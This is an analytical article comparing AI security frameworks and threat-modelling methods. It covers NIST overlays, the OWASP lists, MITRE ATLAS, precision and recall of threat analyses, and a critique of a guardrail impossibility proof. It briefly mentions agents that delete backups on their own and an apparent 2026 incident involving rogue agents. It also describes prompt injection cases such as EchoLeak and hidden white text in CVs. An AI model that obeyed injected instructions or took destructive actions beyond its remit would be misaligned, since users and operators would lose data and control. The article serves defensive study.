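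NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned use cases: generative AI such as assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. In October 2026 it renamed the project to use the government's new term for AI.

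In its January outline, NIST (2026) planned to release the first volumes for public comment by the end of June, but in early December the project's page still listed no newer draft. The overlay for generative AI is planned next and the one for agents last, with the whole series due in 2027 if resources allow. A company with an AI assistant for its staff therefore has no official overlay to follow yet.

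The entry for AC-06, least privilege, shows what an overlay adds. The moderate baseline already includes this control, so the outline keeps the requirement and adds guidance on applying it to predictive AI. The guidance applies least privilege to software, including AI agents, as well as to people. Under it, organisations should consider giving separate identities to the process that trains the model, the service that makes predictions and the agents that monitor it. Each service account should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The entry also lists the stages of the system's life to which the control applies (all of them, for AC-06) and the numbered attacks it helps to prevent.

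One of the outline's two examples is a system that scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and learns from later interviews and hires. Under AC-06, the service that scores CVs could read new applications but not the records of past hires, which only the training process needs. If both used one account, a flaw in the scoring service, which handles files from unknown applicants, could also expose the training data. But least privilege doesn't prevent wrong scores or stop a recruiter from rejecting people on the score alone.

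Other controls in the outline help with wrong scores. Developers would set quality metrics that a model must meet before deployment, and NIST proposes to add output filtering. None of the listed controls deals with the recruiter who relies on the score. NIST says the list is incomplete, and the baseline already includes general measures such as staff training, so this gap may shrink. The outline also adds threat modelling as a control, which the moderate baseline doesn't require. Developers would keep updating their understanding of the threats up to deployment.

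### OWASP's lists for language models and agents

OWASP's lists are much shorter, which makes them an easier place to start. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 ranking for applications built on language models:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, where a system has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job needs
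4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, where heavy use runs up costs or overloads the system
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure, where an attacker reads back text in the model's input that users aren't meant to see
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the search by meaning that retrieval uses
10. Improper output handling

OWASP kept the same ten categories as in 2025 but reordered eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Excessive agency rose to third place as developers gave models more tools. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity says that experts' judgement and the record of real incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency.

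A low rank is a poor reason to ignore an entry. Improper output handling fell to last place, yet data left the company through it in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak. A team that addressed only the first five entries might have improved its defences against the malicious email without ever checking which images the browser would load. The ranking combines all kinds of applications, so each team has to rank the entries again for its own system.

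OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) summarises its ten entries and pairs most of them with incidents. EchoLeak, for example, illustrates the first entry, agent goal hijack, in which hidden text changes what an agent is trying to do. The tenth entry, rogue agents, covers agents that pursue the wrong goal without any attacker, for example by deleting backups to save money. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would fit this entry well.

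The ninth entry, human-agent trust exploitation, covers people who approve a harmful action because an agent recommends it confidently. Nguyen and colleagues describe the agent as usually compromised by an attacker. The entry would apply less clearly to an HR adviser who approves an unintentional error without reading it, but the same test with planted errors would reveal both problems.

### Catalogues of attacks

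MITRE's ATLAS catalogue sorts attacks on AI systems by tactic and technique. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the spring 2025 release, which had 14 tactics, added 19 techniques, and included case studies and mitigations. MITRE keeps revising ATLAS, so a team should work from the current version.

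Splitting an attack into techniques helps a defender find more places to stop it. EchoLeak's long email on many topics fits the ATLAS technique "Retrieval Content Crafting". The email's instruction that Copilot never mention it seems to fit "LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation", since employees rely on the listed sources when they judge an answer. An analyst who recorded only "prompt injection" would probably have focused on the filter for incoming text.

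NIST's own taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately (NIST, 2026). The public can comment until 18 December. The overlay outline identifies attacks by their numbers in the previous edition, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), so NIST may have to revise those references before it finishes the overlays.

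The table shows which entries in each framework apply to the parts of a system that a narrow threat model omits. Numbers in brackets are ranks on OWASP's lists.

| | NIST's outline for predictive AI | OWASP, language models (2026) | OWASP, agents (December 2025) | MITRE ATLAS (spring 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authorised use** | Least privilege; usage restrictions; tags stating what personal data is for | Sensitive information disclosure (2); excessive agency (3) | Tool misuse (2); identity and privilege abuse (3); rogue agents (10) | Impersonation and masquerading, where an attacker poses as someone trusted |
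| **Outputs** | Quality metrics; output filtering; prevention of data theft | Misinformation (7); hidden context exposure (8); improper output handling (10) | Unexpected code execution (5); cascading failures (8) | Exfiltration; manipulation of the parts of an answer that people trust |
| **Logs** | Event logging; review of audit records | No separate entry | No separate entry | Mitigations, but no design for monitoring |
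| **Human work** | No control for people who rely on a prediction | Misinformation (7), when someone acts on it | Human-agent trust exploitation (9) | Only where an attacker deceives someone |

Several of these entries cover less than their names suggest. Least privilege, for example, limits which files an employee can open but not why they open them. The tags on personal data come closer to addressing the case of the HR adviser who uses sick-leave records to choose whom to promote, because software can compare the purpose on the tag with the tool's purpose.

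OWASP's two top-ten lists cover logs the least, although OWASP gives detailed advice on logs elsewhere. A team that used only those lists could easily forget that the log holds a second copy of everything employees typed. SP 800-53 covers logs better, since its full catalogue also has a control for protecting audit records from people who shouldn't read or change them.

### The cybersecurity article of the EU AI Act

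Article 15 of the EU AI Act separates attacks from errors in a similar way. It requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Its cybersecurity paragraph covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause model errors, and attacks on confidentiality. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" does not easily fit a recruiter who has a valid login and misuses a CV-scoring system.

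Other paragraphs of the article require providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use and to make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people. A company that gave its security team only the cybersecurity paragraph would therefore leave out the article's requirements on wrong answers. These duties start on the same dates as the rules on human oversight.

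### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how much each framework covers. They first compiled a technical description of systems in which several agents work together, and had a generative AI model search it for threats. For each threat, the model had to explain why it differed from known risks to a single AI model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the first review. The final list has 193 main threats in nine categories.

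The study scores each of 16 frameworks on every threat. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. Coverage is the share of threats on which a framework scores at least 2. OWASP's work on agents, which includes detailed guidance as well as the top ten, had the highest coverage, at 65.3 percent. ATLAS covered 52.8 percent. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide to managing AI risks across an organisation, covered 48.7 percent.

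OWASP's 65.3 percent coverage amounts to 126 threats, but it got the top score on only 28. For the other 98, a team would find related advice but would have to work out the specific control itself.

Data leakage had a mean score of 1.340 across all the frameworks, the second lowest of the nine categories. (The lowest, at 1.231, was non-determinism, the tendency of a model to behave differently from one run to the next.) Every 2 adds one point to the minimum score and every 3 adds two, so a mean of 1.340 puts limits on how many leakage scores could have reached 2:

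If they were all 2s: 0.340 ÷ 1 = 34 percent

If they were all 3s: 0.340 ÷ 2 = 17 percent

At least two thirds of the leakage scores were 1, which is less alarming than it sounds because the category includes some exotic threats, such as leaks through the internal memory of graphics chips. These frameworks would help a company worried about overshared files more than the average score suggests.

Nguyen and colleagues also write in their abstract that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". This contradicts their own totals, because a framework that covered half or less of every category could not cover 65.3 percent of the whole list, as OWASP does, or 52.8 percent, as ATLAS does. It also contradicts their category scores. OWASP averaged 2.16 on the 19 threats to agents' identity, so it must have scored 2 or more on at least 11 of them. The abstract may misstate another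 result in the paper, that no category had a mean of 1.6 or more across all 16 frameworks.

### How far to trust the scores

The percentages depend heavily on how the AI model and its reviewer divided up the threats. Data leakage has 34 entries and injection has 7, and every entry counts equally. Injection, which OWASP ranks first for language models, therefore makes up less than 4 percent of the total. Five threats got the minimum score under every framework, including "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a catch-all too broad for a specific mitigation.

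When describing their method, Nguyen and colleagues do not say who assigned the scores or whether a second person repeated the scoring. ATLAS beat the NIST framework by only eight threats, so a different scorer could have reversed their order. OWASP's lead over both is larger, but the threat list favours it because the study deliberately left out risks already familiar from single models. The study is decent evidence that OWASP's agent guidance suits teams building groups of agents, but it is a poor basis for choosing a framework for an assistant that only answers questions. It also did not score OWASP's list for language models.

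The scores are also becoming outdated. Nguyen and colleagues assessed the NIST framework together with the 2025 attack taxonomy, which supplied most of its specific advice. The taxonomy now has a draft successor, and NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of the framework on 9 December 2026.

The threat list may be more useful to a company than the scores. One entry describes approval systems that carry out a request automatically if nobody answers in time. An attacker can submit a dangerous request with a two-hour limit on a Friday evening, and it goes through before anyone returns on Monday. Another entry describes an approval button labelled "Update customer record" that hides a direct change to a live database. A team can check its own system for both problems in an afternoon.

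### The case for specialised frameworks

ATLAS reasonably leaves out accidents, such as a tired HR adviser's mistake, because it is a catalogue of attacks and would be harder to use if it listed every office accident. NIST covers accidents in other work. According to NIST, its November 2026 report on incident management covers misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks. Its joint practices with NSA and CISA cover incidents that agents cause without an attacker.

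The organisations also expect people to combine their frameworks. OWASP links its 2026 entries to NIST's publications, ATLAS and its own list for agents. The SAFE-AI report, mentioned by Nguyen and colleagues, matches ATLAS threats to SP 800-53 controls. NIST's overlay outline connects each control to numbered attacks. A team can therefore start with a risk on one list and follow the links to a technique and a control.

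The 16-framework study supports this defence more strongly than its abstract suggests. Only five of the 193 threats scored 1 in every framework, so at least one framework gave some guidance on the other 188, or 97 percent. The best single framework reached 65 percent. However, few companies will read all 16 frameworks, and much of the guidance behind the 97 percent is indirect.

The frameworks work well together for the hidden instruction in a job applicant's CV. OWASP's list classes it as prompt injection, and ATLAS techniques describe how an attacker would word and place the text. NIST's outline offers several controls. One of them, restricting inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, is only partly usable because a recruiter has to accept CVs from strangers. But the company can convert each CV to plain text before anyone reads it, so that white text on a white background becomes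 visible. Least privilege limits the damage if the instruction still gets through.

The combination helps much less with the adviser who approves a wrong draft without reading it. OWASP's lists have two relevant headings, misinformation and human-agent trust exploitation. ATLAS covers this case only if an attacker caused the error, and NIST's outline has no control for the adviser. The company would have to add its own control, such as an approval screen that shows the relevant policy clause, and test it with planted errors.

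A team can find gaps in the frameworks' coverage by writing the matching entries beside each element of its system diagram. If a reviewer or a copy of the log has no entry, the team will have to work out the threats itself.

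## Three threat-modelling methods tested on one company's system

Threat-modelling methods designed for AI can have the same gaps as general frameworks. In 2026 Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three of them to a small or medium-sized company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The methods identified attacks on the system's data and inputs, but not the possibility of it simply sending a customer a wrong report.

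The system has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers analysed only the four processes that use generative AI and the flows directly into and out of them. These processes handle PDF attachments, emails, customer records and the finished reports.

A literature search that began with 337 papers led to three methods:

- **AIaaS** (AI-as-a-Service) groups assets under data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
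- **ADMIn** looks for attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** is a software tool. It adds AI assets such as prompts and pre-trained models to the diagram, and takes threats from public catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS.

The researchers matched the resulting threats to OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks for language models. They marked one risk, vector and embedding weaknesses, as not applicable to this system.

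| OWASP risk | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
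| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Coverage** | 3 ÷ 9 = 33 percent | 4 ÷ 9 = 44 percent | 4 ÷ 9 = 44 percent |

A company that used all three methods would still cover only four of the nine risks, but it would gain some detail about where they occur. For example, it would find information disclosure in the four processes with AIaaS, in three of the outgoing flows with ADMIn, and in all seven places with ThreatFinderAI. The coverage score doesn't reflect this detail, because a method gets the same credit for finding a risk in one place as in seven.

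### Why the methods missed the wrong report

Suppose the model misreads a growth rate of 3.1 percent in a PDF as 31 percent, and the customer invests based on the report. Nobody has tampered with the dataset, the model or the input, so an analyst who asks how an attacker could damage each of them has no reason to list this error.

The other gaps have similar causes. Improper output handling happens in whatever program receives the model's text, such as the dashboard that displays the reports. Excessive agency depends on what the surrounding software lets the model do, but a box labelled "model" looks the same in a diagram whether the model can only flag duplicate emails or can also delete them.

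The study's scope may have made the methods look worse. The researchers covered only the AI processes and their immediate flows, leaving out the dashboard and the people who read it, which is where bad output does its harm. They also left a category blank when unsure that a threat matched it. Because there are nine categories, each such decision changes a method's score by 11 percentage points. The study tested only one system, so it can't show which method is better in general.

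Seven developers from the company then rated the methods on seven points, such as effort and usefulness. ThreatFinderAI came first on every point. All three methods got their lowest ratings for sociotechnical threats, which arise from the way people and software work together. This is consistent with the coverage result but may just repeat it, because the developers hadn't used the methods and had read a report that included that result.

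The developers' written comments are more informative. One said of data leaks through cloud services that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". A method that finds risks developers would miss can be worth using even if it covers only four. The developers also wanted templates, a short training session and a link to the software they use to track their work.

### Precision, recall and the answer key

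Researchers can use OWASP's list to see which kinds of threat a method misses. To count the individual threats it misses, they need an answer key, a list of the threats that experts think the system faces. They can then calculate precision, the share of an analyst's threats that are correct, and recall, the share of the threats in the answer key that the analyst found.

Suppose the experts list ten threats for the email system, of which six are attacks and four are failures without an attacker, such as the misread growth rate. An analyst lists six threats. Five are among the experts' six attacks, and the other is impossible in this system.

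Precision: 5 ÷ 6 = 83 percent

Recall: 5 ÷ 10 = 50 percent

If the experts had considered only attacks, they would have listed six threats, and the same analyst's recall would have been 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent. A narrow threat model can therefore look almost complete when it is scored against an equally narrow list.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, the best-known evaluation of STRIDE, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had ten teams of students use the method to analyse a digital newspaper system. The teams listed 260 threats, of which 211 were correct (81 percent precision). They missed 387, so their combined recall was 35 percent (211 of 598). One team missed 2 threats and another missed 52. Teams that spent longer on the work did not reliably do better.

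The answer key came from STRIDE's own catalogue of threats. Two of the researchers decided which entries applied to the system, and each applicable entry for which a team gave no example counted as a missed threat. Threats outside the catalogue could not count as missed, so recall against everything that could go wrong was probably even lower. Professionals might do better than students.

Precision also depends on the marking rules. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 students analysed a home monitoring system. Some examined each element of the diagram, and others examined the interactions between elements. Average precision was 40 percent for the element group and 43 percent for the interaction group, compared with 62 and 58 percent in the original experiment. Individual teams ranged from 0 to 87 percent.

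Precision was low partly because some threats were incompletely documented. The researchers marked a threat as wrong if it lacked a description or a stated assumption, although the instructions had made assumptions optional. One team had 63 threats marked wrong. The experiment didn't measure recall, so it can't show how many threats the students missed.

Industry specialists made no outright errors in *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019). A team using STRIDE documented 27 threats, and a team using a variant that produces shorter lists documented 13. The researchers set aside 15 of the STRIDE team's threats because the descriptions gave too little information, which left 12. The specialists' perfect precision score excludes those 15, though engineers would struggle to fix a threat they can't understand. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka studied this problem by interviewing 15 people about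 which details in automatically generated threat reports they could act on.

The answer key can also be wrong. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) tested a security scanner against an answer key fixed beforehand, which listed 12 cases where the scanner should report a problem. It reported 9 and raised no false alarms, for a recall of 75 percent and a precision of 100 percent. The paper argues that the three misses were not errors, because the predicted attacks hadn't worked. That may be right, but an answer key is much less useful if researchers can excuse misses after seeing the results, so it is sensible that the paper still reports the 75 percent.

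### Comparing two analysts

A company rarely has a complete list of the threats to its own system to check an analysis against, but it can ask two people to analyse the system separately and compare their lists. Three of Scandariato and colleagues' teams chose to analyse the newspaper system's features for readers and advertisers, and found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats. Even if the longest list included every correct threat on the shortest, the two would share only 15 of 53 threats, or 28 percent.

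The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both analysts missed. (Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.) Suppose one analyst finds 12 threats, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's threats. If she also found half of all the threats, there are about 20:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two lists contain 16 different threats, so about four are missing. This estimate assumes that the analysts work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. Two analysts with the same checklist will tend to miss the same threats, which makes the estimate too low. It makes sense to have the second list written by someone with a different job, such as the person who answers customers' complaints about the reports.

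The second analyst could also be a language model. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, asked five models to sort six threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE categories. Average accuracy was between 63 and 71 percent, depending on whether the prompt included examples and whether the models could search the internet. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 61 percent, because "no" was the correct answer to 22 of the 36 yes-or-no decisions each model made.

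The models often missed knock-on effects. For instance, they classed eavesdropping as information disclosure but did not identify that it can also lead to spoofing and tampering. Some of their other errors are debatable. They all classed the impersonation of a network component as spoofing, while the answer key classed it only as information disclosure, because users would then reveal information. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy acknowledge that theirs may not be the only valid classification. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

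Sorting threats that someone else has found is also easier than finding them. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, plan a tool that would write whole threat models, and note that there is no agreed benchmark for judging the results. One of the 20 possible measures they collected from earlier work is accuracy, which counts every non-threat that an analyst leaves out as a correct decision. That works for a fixed set of 36 decisions, but nobody can say how many non-threats a whole system has.

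### Attacking the finished system

Testers can also try the attacks. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, used an adapted version of STRIDE on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. They prepared 50 hostile prompts of five kinds and ran each three times. After they added two defences, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 80 to 15 percent. (The figures are presumably rounded, since several are impossible with 30 trials for each kind of attack.)

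The first result shows that the threat was real, and the drop suggests that the defences work against prompts like these. But the researchers chose both the attacks and the defences, so an attacker who adapted to the defences might do much better. They also tested only threats they already had in mind, so the test could not reveal what their threat model had left out.

Testers who haven't seen the threat model are more useful for finding gaps in it, because any successful attack that isn't on the list is a missed threat. Even these testers will mostly find attacks, so to find the misread growth rate, the company needs to give the system ordinary PDFs with known figures and check the reports against them.

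### Fitting the list to real incidents

Another way to check a list of threats is to see whether it covers past incidents. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 reports from the public AI Incident Database into nine categories. Misuse accounted for 81 of them (61 percent), unreliable outputs for 36 (27 percent) and supply chain problems for 7 (5 percent). Every incident fitted one of the categories, which Huwyler presents as validation.

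If these figures are roughly right, the three methods tested on the email system had no category for a kind of failure that caused more than a quarter of the incidents. The comparison is loose because the database covers many kinds of AI systems and includes only incidents that became public. Huwyler suggests that the counts for bias and for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, may be low because companies did not disclose these failures.

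The 100 percent result is much weaker evidence. Huwyler's misuse category covers AI used for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes", and includes prompt injection, deepfakes, disinformation and staff use of unapproved tools. These have different causes and need different controls. Nearly every incident would probably fit categories this broad. A scheme with only two categories, misuse and everything else, would also classify every incident, but it would not help a company decide what to fix.

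Two people working independently might put the same incident in different categories. EchoLeak could count as misuse because it used prompt injection, as a privacy threat because it leaked sensitive data, or as a threat to intellectual property, where Huwyler lists data exfiltration. The paper reports no check by a second person. Some problems are also hard to place in any category, such as entries missing from Copilot's audit log or a reviewer approving a draft without reading it.

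The paper also describes its evidence inconsistently. The methods section describes incidents from 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. The results section describes incidents reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025, with misuse the most common and few cases of bias. The paper also gives the number of specific threats as 52 in one place and 53 elsewhere (the list has 53). The percentages are a poor basis for setting priorities until someone explains which sample produced them.

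A company can run a more demanding version of this check on its own records by asking, for each past incident or complaint, whether the threat model already had an entry specific enough to suggest a control. An entry such as "the report misstates a figure from the customer's PDF" would be specific enough for an incident of that kind, but "misuse" would be too broad for almost any incident.

### NIST's proof about guardrails

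In June 2026 NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop an AI system from carrying out forbidden requests. If the proof is correct, it might seem to imply that no threat model can be complete.

The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a famous result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that a finite set of rules cannot prove every true statement in mathematics. The main argument has four steps:

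1. Take all the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless words.
2. Pick a large number, *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many blocked prompts, therefore, every program that outputs the prompt is longer than *n* bits.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this about a particular prompt. A program could then search through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found one that the checker accepted, and output that prompt.
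4. The search program needs little more space than it takes to write down *n*, so for a large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. It would output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never prove the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

This establishes that there are true statements about blocked prompts that no checker can verify. But those statements are about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful or whether a filter lets it through, and the argument uses only prompts that the policy already blocks. Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts will get past any policy therefore doesn't follow. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, since it is finite and nothing gets past it, although it would be useless in practice. Vassilev's second version, for systems that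 accept only prompts of limited length, uses the same kind of statement and has the same gap.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues provide better support for the practical claim, because they beat most published defences with adapted attacks. NIST's advice is sound even without the proof. It recommends constantly searching for new hostile prompts, updating the guardrails to stop them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds.

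A threat model could be complete even if every useful filter can be beaten. A single entry, "someone finds a prompt that gets past the filter", covers all such prompts, and a team can write it without knowing any of them. But the team can't treat the filter as a sufficient response to that entry. Even a perfect filter would not fix a threat model that left out the customer who acts on a wrong market report.
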